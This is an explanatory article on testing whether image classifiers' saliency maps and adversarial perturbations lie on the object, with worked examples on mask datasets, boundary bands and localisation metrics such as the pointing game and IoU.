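# Using segmentation masks to test whether saliency maps and adversarial perturbations fall on the object

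## What does it mean to ask whether a network uses the object?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "ship" or "dog". Its accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly, which doesn't show which part of a photograph produced the label. Most photographs of ships also contain water, so a network that had learned to recognise only water would still score well on ships, and the problem might go unnoticed until someone tested it on a photograph of a ship in dry dock.

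Segmentation masks, which assign each pixel of a picture to a region, make it possible to check whether a network uses the object. The object mask marks every pixel of the object of interest, and everything outside it is background, except for a narrow band along the outline. A researcher can add up how much of a saliency map (an array that scores each pixel's importance to the network's output) falls on the object. The same sum works for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image, computed to make a network misclassify it. The researcher can also alter only the object, or only the background, and see whether the network's label changes. The results of these tests can disagree badly on a single picture, so they are not interchangeable.

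### What happens when the background changes

A network that relies on the background may fail when the background changes. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. A ResNet-50, a common type of image network, labelled 93.6% of the test images correctly, but only 74.9% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Without the 240 mismatched images in training, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

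The effect of the background varies a great deal with the object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and tested 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Li used half of the classifiers to find the most damaging combinations. Their accuracy on airplanes was 51 percentage points lower against buildings than against plain grey, but only 4 points lower against clouds. Accuracy on dogs hardly fell on any background. Li then tested the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects on new photographs, with classifiers that had not been used to choose it. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments.

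Larger models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, and told it in the prompt to ignore the background, but it reached only 70.6% on the worst Waterbirds combination. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, whether a named object was in a picture. The models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, when the answer suited the scene, and around 60 when it did not. That comparison used only 50 questions of each kind; on a larger set of 2,000 questions whose answers did not suit the scene, GPT-5 scored 78.6. Reliance on the background also differs between designs. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that classifiers built from image generators lost 15 to 19 points when the background changed, while OpenCLIP,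 which matches images to text, lost about 2.

A network can be right to use the background. Water is real evidence for a ship, and a network that ignores it loses useful information. Relying on the background becomes a problem when the pictures in use no longer resemble the training pictures.

### Class scores and gradients

For each label it knows, a classifier computes a number, the class score or logit, and returns the label with the highest one. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

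$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Saliency methods mostly use this score instead of the class probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that the probability of "ship" can rise just because the score of "airliner" has dropped, while the score of "ship" concerns only ships.

The gradient of the class score is a list with one entry for each colour value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that value moved a little. If the entry is 0.5, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Taken together the entries give a linear approximation of the network around the image $x_0$,

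$$S_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b,$$

where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $b$ a constant. The approximation holds close to $x_0$. It covers a slight darkening of the sea, and may be useless for predicting what happens if the sea disappears.

### Three ways to make a saliency map

The plain gradient map is made from this list. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, so a bright spot marks a place where a small change would move the score a lot, in either direction. These maps take only one backward pass through the network to compute, and they tend to look speckled. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object, and the maps did carry some information about location. Boxes drawn from them had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, although the network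 was trained without any location annotations.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network builds a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU):

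$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map is coarse because the grid is coarse. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph smooths the blocks but adds no detail, so a highlight on a ship's mast three pixels wide will always cover much of the surrounding sky too.

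Occlusion tests which parts of an image matter to a network without using a gradient. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability drops most where the square hides the part that matters most. They wanted to find out whether a network was locating the object or using the surrounding context. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball". The method is slow because every position needs a fresh run of the network, and the square also adds something new to the picture. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2016 survey of such methods, describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels to reduce the risk of accidentally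 adding a feature.

All of these methods are about a decade old or more and remain in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) includes them among the 13 methods it compares on eight networks. Most of these networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process the patches together.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An attacker who could change an image freely could replace a ship with any other object, so an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ comes with a size limit $\varepsilon$. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every colour value by up to $\varepsilon$, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker make larger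 changes to a few values by changing the rest less.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from the loss $L$, the quantity that training reduces, which grows as the correct class becomes less probable. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss and moves every colour value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

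$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, and a score gives each value a weight of size 0.001. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.004. The first perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. An attacker with the same ℓ2 limit could instead change 15 colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

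It is doubtful that real networks are linear enough for this explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The FGSM attack works whether or not the assumption is correct.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

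$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step, the gradient is computed afresh at each $x^t$, and $\Pi$ brings the result back within the size limit. Under ℓ∞ that means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The usual ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too long.

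FGSM changes every colour value by the same amount wherever the gradient is not zero, so the share of the perturbation's magnitude inside the object's mask equals the object's share of the picture. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, they got nearly the same loss each time, but the perturbations were almost at right angles to one another, so different runs may perturb different parts of the picture.

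### Three questions about one ship

There are three separate questions: whether the saliency map lies on the object, whether the perturbation does, and whether the decision depends on the object.

Imagine a photograph of a small ship on a wide sea, and a network that knows only "ship" and "airliner". Let $s$ be the amount of visible ship, which is 1 here, and $w$ the amount of visible water, which is 3. Let $t$ be the strength of a faint texture in the water that happens to resemble part of an airliner; in the original photograph it is 0. Suppose the scores are

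$$S_{\text{ship}} = 8\min(w, 1) + 2s, \qquad S_{\text{airliner}} = 6 + 5t.$$

Water can add at most 8 points to the ship score, and one unit of water is enough to add all 8. The photograph has three units, so a slight change to the water doesn't affect the score, but a slight change to the ship does. The plain gradient map therefore lies entirely on the ship.

An attacker wants to close the gap between the two scores. Each unit of texture added to the water closes it by 5, and each unit of ship faded out closes it by 2. An ℓ2 attack changes the two in the same 5:2 ratio, so 71% of the perturbation falls on the water and 29% on the ship. Raising $t$ to 0.70 and lowering $s$ to 0.72 flips the label, because "airliner" then scores 9.50 and "ship" scores 9.44.

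Removing whole regions gives this:

| Picture | Ship score | Airliner score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| As taken | 10 | 6 | ship |
| Ship removed | 8 | 6 | ship |
| A third of the water hidden | 10 | 6 | ship |
| All water removed | 2 | 6 | airliner |

The network labels an empty sea "ship" and a ship without a sea "airliner". Its decision depends on the water, although the gradient map is wholly on the ship. Sliding a modest grey square over the image would not have revealed this, because hiding a third of the water does not affect the output. If we swap the ship and the water in the formula, the map lies wholly on the water, although the ship decides the label.

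Localisation is spatial agreement between a map or perturbation and an annotated region. Faithfulness is agreement between a saliency map and what influences the network's output. The gradient map of the imagined ship has perfect localisation, but whether it is faithful depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of its example tests changes the input and compares the change in score with the change the map predicts. For small changes, the ship map passes this test without error. Another deletes the region marked as important and checks for a large fall in the score. The ship map does poorly on this test, because deleting the ship lowers the score by 2 points while deleting the water lowers it by 8. The deletion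 test is the relevant one for someone worried about ships in dry dock.

Results on real ship images somewhat resemble the imagined example. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background and found that background noise often harmed the classification of ships more. Some of their Grad-CAM maps for ships gave high scores to water and coastline. Averaged over all classes, though, the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object masks was similar across networks, while the networks' responses to noise differed widely, so the maps alone would not have revealed most of that difference.

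In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether changing a network's saliency map also changes its decisions. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added cues that matched the correct label during training, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training methods that penalise saliency off the clothing, or align the map with the object mask, raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the cues no longer matched the labels, the same methods raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that used the masks to alter the training images raised it by up to 4.8 points. The most effective method blanked out everything except the clothing, though it helped less when the cue was a colour cast over the whole image, because the cast remained on the clothing.

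## Which annotations are used, and what happens at the boundary?

All of these tests need a mask for every picture, and usually a person has to draw it, which is slow. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on a yearly image recognition contest, estimate that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. By the end of the contest, checking took up about half of the annotators' time. Collections of masks are therefore much smaller than the photograph collections that networks train on, and some were drawn more carefully than others.

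### Five collections of masks

The last release of PASCAL VOC, a dataset produced by a contest, has public masks for 2,913 images, which contain 6,929 objects from 20 classes such as boat, dog and sofa (Everingham and Winn, 2012, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*). Tracing each outline exactly would have taken far longer, so annotators left a border five pixels wide, in which a pixel may belong to the object or the background, and labelled it "void". They also used this label for objects that were ambiguous or mostly hidden, and for things too small to mark one by one, such as people in a crowd. The contest's scoring excludes all void pixels.

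*Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, introduced the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which has 7,349 photographs of 37 breeds. Its masks have three regions: the animal's body, the background, and an "ambiguous" region that contains the body's outline and any accessories, such as a collar. The pictures are easier than most because annotators discarded those in which the pet was off-centre, badly lit or wearing clothes. The pets are also large. The paper reports that labelling the whole picture "pet" scores 45% on intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area covered by at least one of them. When one mask covers the whole picture, the IoU equals the object's share of the picture, so the average pet fills about 45% of its photograph. Even a saliency map spread evenly over the picture would therefore have about 45% of its total on the pet.

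The bird dataset CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, but the origin of its masks is less clear. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes boxes, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 attributes, but no masks. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists segmentation labels, and the abstract of *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, which describes the smaller original version, mentions "a rough bird segmentation" for each image. Conclusions that depend on a few pixels at the edge of these birds would be unsafe without first inspecting the masks. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs are in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

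ImageNet-S is the largest of the five collections. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides masks for 39,842 validation and test images and 9,190 training images. The masks cover 919 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and leave out those, such as "bookshop" and "valley", that have no clear object to outline. Annotators enlarged small images to 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and clicked about 400 to 500 points around the objects in each image. They marked parts that were hard to tell apart as "ignore". To measure consistency, four annotators outlined the same 100 images. The average IoU between two annotators' masks was 98.7%, but 93.4% for objects that filled less than 5% of the image. Boundary IoU, which compares only the parts of two masks that lie close to their outlines, was 92.4%. These figures measure consistency more than accuracy, because people who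 follow the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

Moayeri and colleagues built the RIVAL10 dataset for their noise experiment. It has 26,484 images in 10 classes, each made from two ImageNet classes ("ship" combines ocean liners and container vessels). Every image has a mask for the object and one for each attribute it shows, from a list of 18 that includes wheels, beaks and floppy ears. Seven of the attributes, including "metallic" and "wet", describe the whole object and reuse its mask. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were paid ten cents for each attribute mask they drew, which Moayeri and colleagues estimated took 30 to 45 seconds. Some of the images already had reference masks, and the workers' masks had an average IoU of 0.745 with these. The masks of whole objects may be better, because this figure comes from attribute masks, many of which cover small parts such as ears.

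To convert these IoU figures to pixels, suppose the true object is a disc with a radius of 50 pixels and an annotator draws a smaller disc with the same centre. The annotator's outline is a third of a pixel too far in at an IoU of 98.7%, and about 7 pixels too far in at 74.5%. Real errors are less regular, but with a mask at 74.5%, some saliency will probably land on the wrong side of the outline.

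A well-drawn mask can also mark the wrong object. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) checked the labels of CUB and ImageNet with bird experts and found error rates of at least 4%. Gao and colleagues, partly using image classifiers, corrected 296 mislabelled images and found 942 with missing labels.

### Boxes and automatic masks

A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object, takes much less work to draw than a mask but includes a lot of background. On 1,000 ImageNet-S images, Nishankar and colleagues found that masks covered 18% of the image on average and boxes 59%, so the boxes contained more than twice as much background as object. Compact shapes would not produce such a gap, since a disc fills 79% of its box. The gap is probably this large partly because Nishankar and colleagues drew a single box around everything in the mask. If two dogs lie at opposite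 ends of a sofa, that box contains most of the sofa, and a saliency map could lie entirely on the sofa and still be inside the box.

Segmentation programs can produce masks without an annotator. Parkhi and colleagues used GrabCut, an older method that separates an object from its surroundings largely by colour, and its masks had an IoU of 65% with the hand-drawn ones. On the disc, that corresponds to an outline almost 10 pixels too far in. The effect on their breed classifier was fairly small: its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 59.2% when they gave it the hand-drawn masks instead. Errors of this size would matter much more for measuring how much saliency lies on a pet.

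Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object from a click or a box, and the 2025 version, SAM 3, can outline every object that matches a short phrase. These models make it practical to test a classifier on pictures that have no hand-drawn masks. However, the segmentation model and the classifier may make the same mistake. If the segmentation model includes a ship's wake in the ship's mask, a classifier that relies on the wake will appear to rely on the ship. The segmentation model may also do worst on the pictures that matter most, such as a white bird on snow. An evaluator can check for these errors by outlining about a hundred of the pictures by hand and comparing those masks with the model's, scoring the boundary separately.

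Masks that come from saliency maps are a worse choice for this purpose. Moayeri and colleagues describe an earlier dataset whose makers used saliency maps to find the regions that networks respond to, and labelled these regions "core" or "spurious". These regions are useful for studying what networks have learned, but using them to check whether saliency maps are in the right place would be circular.

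### Why the outline matters so much

A large part of a saliency map can fall in the narrow strip along an object's outline. Brightness and colour usually change sharply there, and the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to such changes. The outline also carries information about what the object is, but it isn't obvious whether to attribute that information to the object or the background. A ship's silhouette exists only because the ship differs from the sky behind it, so a network that recognises the silhouette is using both.

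Masks are also least reliable at the boundary. When Gao and colleagues compared their four annotators' masks by eye, most of the differences were there. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because fur, motion blur and coarse pixels leave no exact line to find. A pixel at the edge of a hull, for example, may contain both hull and sky.

Another problem is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In several of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, the grid has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Suppose the outline runs exactly between two cells, and the map has the value 1 in the cell on the object and 0 in the cell on the background. Enlarging the map normally blends neighbouring cells, so the value falls steadily from 1 at the centre of the first cell to 0 at the centre of the second, 32 pixels away. The value is 0.5 at the outline, and the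 first 16 pixels of background have some saliency, although the original map had none there.

### Three ways to treat the boundary band

An evaluator can count the boundary band as part of the object, count it as background, or score it separately. This choice can change the result by more than the difference between two networks.

Take a disc with a radius of 50 pixels in the middle of a 224 × 224 image. It covers π × 50² = 7,854 of the 50,176 pixels, or 16%. A band that extends 5 pixels to either side of the outline covers

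$$\pi\,(55^2 - 45^2) = 3{,}142$$

pixels, which is equal to 40% of the disc's area, although the band is only 10 pixels wide.

This example uses three hypothetical saliency maps for the picture. The outline-heavy map has 40% of its total on the part of the disc inside the band, 30% in the band (half on each side of the outline) and 30% in the rest of the picture. The blurred map, which resembles an enlarged Grad-CAM map, has a value of 1 up to 34 pixels from the centre, then falls steadily to 0 at 66 pixels. The even map has the same value everywhere. The table gives the object share, which is the fraction of each map's total that lies on the pixels counted as the object.

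| Treatment of the band | Outline-heavy map | Blurred map | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No band, split at the outline | 55% | 83% | 16% |
| Band counts as object | 70% | 91% | 19% |
| Band counts as background | 40% | 72% | 13% |
| Band left out altogether | 57% | 89% | 14% |

Whether most of the outline-heavy map falls on the object depends on how the boundary is treated. The blurred map is centred correctly, but the enlargement alone puts 17% of its total outside the disc. The even map shows how much of the change is due to area, since a larger object region catches more of any map, including one that contains no information.

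Counting the band as object suits a test of whether a network ignores the object altogether, because saliency on the silhouette then counts as saliency on the object. However, so does saliency on the strip of water right beside the hull. Counting the band as background is stricter. A high object share is then good evidence that the saliency lies well within the object, but a low share may only mean that the map is coarse.

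It is usually better to score the boundary band separately, because this shows how much saliency falls there. In the outline-heavy map, 30% of the saliency lies on the band, which covers 6% of the picture, so the density there is almost five times the average. Leaving the band out, as the VOC scoring does, hides this. For segmentation programs, Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin (2013) mention a measure called the trimap, which concentrates on the boundary region instead.

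Many studies use no boundary band. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) cut perturbations along the ImageNet-S outlines and called everything outside "background". Moayeri and colleagues also divided each picture into two regions when they added noise. Leaving out the band keeps an experiment simple, and it probably does little harm when the object is large and the mask is carefully drawn.

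It is riskier for small objects. For a disc of radius $R$ and a band that extends $w$ pixels to either side, the band's area divided by the disc's area is

$$\frac{4\pi R w}{\pi R^2} = \frac{4w}{R}.$$

With $w$ = 5, the band's area is 20% of the disc's area when the disc has a radius of 100 pixels, and 100% when the radius is 20. Gao and colleagues attribute their annotators' lower agreement on small objects to the same effect. A band of fixed width therefore affects some pictures in a dataset far more than others, and an average over the dataset can hide this.

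Some errors at the boundary come from how the files are handled. Shrinking a picture from 500 pixels wide to 224 reduces a five-pixel VOC border to just over two pixels. According to *Oxford-IIIT Pet Dataset*, a guide for users of the annotation program PyImageLabeling, the Oxford-IIIT Pet masks use 1 for the animal, 2 for the background and 3 for the boundary. A program that resizes a mask by averaging neighbouring numbers can turn a pixel between animal and boundary into a 2, which means background, so resizing has to copy the nearest label. And since no region is labelled 0, code that treats every non-zero pixel as object, a common convention for simple masks, will count the entire picture as pet.

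### Eroding and dilating the mask

Eroding a mask by 5 pixels removes every object pixel within 5 pixels of the background, and dilating it by 5 pixels adds every background pixel within 5 pixels of the object. On the disc, erosion leaves a radius of 45, which counts the band as background, and dilation produces a radius of 55, which counts it as object. An evaluator can repeat the calculation for a series of erosion and dilation sizes to see whether the conclusion holds.

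Suppose network A produces the outline-heavy map above, with 40% of its saliency in the object's interior, 30% in the band around the outline and 30% beyond the band. Network B has 48% in the interior, 10% in the band (again half on each side of the outline) and 42% beyond it. With the mask as drawn, A has the higher object share, 55% against 53%. Dilating the mask by 5 pixels widens A's lead to 70% against 58%, but eroding it by 5 pixels puts B ahead, 48% against 40%. It would be wrong to report that A relies more on the object, because A's map has more saliency around the outline and B's has more in the interior, a difference that a single object share doesn't capture.

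The amount by which the mask is shrunk or grown should reflect the likely error. For the ImageNet-S masks, a pixel or two will cover most disagreement between annotators, except perhaps on small objects. Rougher masks may need 5 to 10 pixels. For a map enlarged from 7 × 7 cells, half a cell, or 16 pixels, is reasonable. The object share of the blurred map rises from 45% when the mask shrinks by 16 pixels to 100% when it grows by 16. Some increase is inevitable, since the even map's share also rises, from 7% to 27%, so each result needs to be compared with the even map's share for the same mask.

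Eroding the disc by 16 pixels removes more than half of its area. Even an erosion of 5 pixels removes any part of an object narrower than about 10 pixels, such as a ship's mast or a bird's legs, so the test then covers only the bulkier parts. Dilation adds area outside the object. It fills the gaps between the legs of a chair, and can spread into a neighbouring object unless the evaluator prevents it. If two networks rank in the same order under all these erosions and dilations, an inaccurate outline is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

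### What belongs to the object?

No amount of erosion will help if the mask marks the wrong things, and here the datasets follow different rules.

When a picture contains several ships, the score for "ship" can depend on any of them, so the object mask should normally include them all. VOC also provides a mask that separates individual objects, so an evaluator could check whether a network relies on just one ship. In the validation and test parts of ImageNet-S, 8.6% of the images contain more than one of the 919 classes, and annotators outlined the objects of all those classes. In the training images, they outlined only objects of the image's own class and marked the others "ignore". If an airliner flies over the ship, an evaluator who doesn't adjust for this difference will count saliency on the airliner as off the object in a test image but exclude it in a training image.

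Something in front of the object, such as a branch across a bird, is not part of it. Under CAM2's labelling rules, mostly copied from the 2007 VOC guidelines, annotators draw a box around only the visible part of an object. A mask that follows the same principle has a gap where the branch is, and the gap has its own edges. If a branch 10 pixels wide crosses the middle of the 50-pixel disc, a band of 5 pixels on either side of the gap's edges adds about 1,800 pixels to the 3,142 in the band around the disc, and half of the added pixels lie on the branch. A 7 × 7 map can't separate the branch from the bird. For coarse maps it may be better to exclude such pictures, or to fill the gap and report it.

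Shadows and reflections lie outside the object but are caused by it. A ship's reflection in calm water has much of the ship's shape and colour, so a network that uses it is not simply relying on water. Whether to count the reflection as part of the object depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is whether the network will recognise ships in dry dock, the reflection should count as background, because it will be missing there. Researchers might mark reflections separately if they only want to know whether the network has learned the shape of a ship. Most importantly, they should decide this before looking at the saliency maps, because it is tempting to be generous to a map that is nearly right.

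The same applies to context in general. In VOC, "background" means anything outside the 20 classes, so a bed under a dog is background, while a sofa has its own label. Gao and colleagues noticed that spiders and spider webs, which are separate ImageNet classes, usually appear in the same picture. A web is real evidence for the label "spider", as the surrounding water is for "ship", but saliency on the web should still count as off the object because the mask marks where the spider is, not what helps identify it.

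## How is the share of a saliency map on the object calculated?

Given a mask and a rule for the boundary, an evaluator can score a saliency map in at least six ways. Some use only the brightest pixel, while others use the order of the pixels or their values, so which of two maps scores higher can depend on the metric.

The calculations in this section all use the same example, an image of 10 × 10 pixels with an object that covers 20 pixels. On the object, 12 pixels have a saliency of 3 and the other 8 have a saliency of 1. In the background, 24 pixels have a saliency of 1 and the other 56 have a saliency of 0. There is no boundary band. In the formulas, $R_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, $M$ is the set of object pixels, $|M|$ is the number of object pixels, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the image.

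### The pointing game

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. In the example the highest value is 3, and all 12 pixels with that value are on the object, so the map scores a hit. Over a dataset, the accuracy for each class is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

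and the final score is the mean over the classes.

This test needs no threshold and works for maps on any scale, but the result depends on one pixel. If every background pixel in the example had a saliency of 2.9, the map would still score a hit. In a speckled map, one stray pixel can decide the result, so the 2016 evaluation blurred some maps slightly first, which improved their scores a little.

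The same evaluation counted a hit if the pixel fell within 15 pixels of the object, because some of the maps were only 7 cells wide before enlargement. *There and Back Again* (2020) kept this margin, which matters much more for small objects than for large ones. For a disc with a radius of 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the margin enlarges the target from 16% of the image to 26%. With a radius of 10 pixels, the target grows from 0.6% to 3.9%, so a randomly chosen pixel is six times as likely to hit it.

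The pointing game also needs a rule for ties, when several pixels share the highest score. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a comparison of saliency methods on ImageNet-S, a tie counts as a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Under this rule, a map that gives every pixel the same value always scores a hit. KernelSHAP won the pointing game there. It divides the image into patches and gives all the pixels in a patch the same value, so it scored a hit if any pixel of its best patch was on the object. It lost first place when the evaluators instead drew one pixel at random from that patch.

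### Object share

The object share, which the previous section used to compare boundary rules, has this formula:

$$\text{object share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}$$

In the example, saliency on the object adds up to 12 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 44 and saliency on the background adds up to 24, so the object's share is 44/68 = 0.65. If the background value were 2.9 everywhere, the map would still count as a hit in the pointing game, but the object's share would be only 0.16.

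This metric has several names because different groups published it between October 2019 and March 2020. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the energy-based pointing game. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, used it to compare versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. Later work calls their version attribution localisation. Both papers used bounding boxes, although *Score-CAM* acknowledges that masks would be more accurate. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used masks and called the metric relevance mass accuracy.

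The same name can also refer to two metrics. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses "attribution mass ratio" both for the share of a map on the object and for a metric that divides the image into core, boundary band and background, and it warns against comparing the two.

The object share does not depend on how saliency is spread within the object. A map with all its saliency on one pixel of a dog's ear has a share of 1. Arras and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a network may use only part of an object. Faint saliency in the background can add up and lower the share. If the 50-pixel disc has a saliency of 1 throughout and the rest of the picture has 0.1, the object share is only 0.65, although most people would probably say that the map picks out the disc very clearly.

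### Rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues also proposed relevance rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels. It takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, $T_K$, where $K$ is the size of the object mask, and calculates what fraction of them are on the object:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K}, \qquad K = |M|$$

In the example $K$ is 20. The 12 pixels with a saliency of 3 come first, which leaves 8 places for the 32 pixels with a saliency of 1, of which 8 are on the object. If we break the ties at random, object pixels fill an average of 8 × 8/32 = 2 of those places, so the expected rank accuracy is (12 + 2)/20 = 0.70. A program that breaks ties by position in the image could return anything from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on where the object is. Ties can easily occur with Grad-CAM, because its ReLU sets many cells to exactly zero.

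Raising the 12 brightest pixels from 3 to 300 would leave the rank accuracy at 0.70 but increase the object share to 0.99. Rank accuracy is therefore safer when a few extreme values dominate a map, but worse when the size of the differences between pixel values matters.

*Playing the Network Backward* uses a fixed $K$ of 1,000 pixels instead of the mask size. The disc with a radius of 50 pixels contains 7,854 pixels, so for that object the test covers only the brightest part of the map. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels contains 314, so at most 314 of the 1,000 pixels can fall on it, and even a perfect map would score only about 0.31.

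### Thresholds

Intersection over union (IoU), which the previous section used to compare two masks, can also compare a saliency map with a mask. The evaluator first chooses a threshold $\tau$ and keeps the pixels $B_\tau$ whose saliency is at least $\tau$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B_\tau \cap M|}{|B_\tau \cup M|}$$

At a threshold of half the maximum, or 1.5, only the 12 brightest pixels remain. All 12 are on the object, so the IoU is 12/20 = 0.60. At a quarter of the maximum, 44 pixels remain, including the entire object, and the IoU falls to 20/44 = 0.45. At zero, the whole image remains and the IoU is 0.20.

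Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because a map must cover the whole object to score highly. If a network recognises a dog only by its face, and the face is a quarter of the dog, a map that marks exactly the face has an IoU of 0.25 but an object share of 1.

The best threshold also differs between saliency methods. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* ran a test that drew boxes around the brightest regions of each map. It set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and tuned the multiple for each method. The best multiple was 5 for plain gradients and 1 for class activation maps (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. In the 10 × 10 example, whose mean is 0.68, a threshold at the mean gives an IoU of 0.45, and a threshold at five times the mean leaves no pixels.

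*Rethinking Localization Map* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calculates the IoU at many thresholds and reports the highest, instead of fixing one threshold. For the existing methods tested, the best threshold was always below 65 out of 255, and for CAM it was 33, so a threshold at half the maximum would have been much too high. Comparing methods by their highest IoU is fairer, but the scores are optimistic because finding the best threshold requires the masks.

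Large highlighted regions can inflate an IoU. To counter this, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also divide the overlap by the highlighted area alone in *SL-CBM* (2026) and call the result compact IoU. This is precision, the fraction of highlighted pixels that lie on the object. In the example it is 12/12 = 1, but a map with only one highlighted pixel would also score 1 if that pixel were on the object. The extended pointing game in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) also measures precision. It counts a hit or a miss for every pixel above a threshold, because earlier researchers had found the original game "too forgiving".

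Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also weight their scores by the network's classification accuracy. If they multiply the two, a network with 90% accuracy and an IoU of 0.60 gets the same score, 0.54, as a network with 60% accuracy and an IoU of 0.90. Reporting accuracy separately is better for readers who want to know where the saliency lies.

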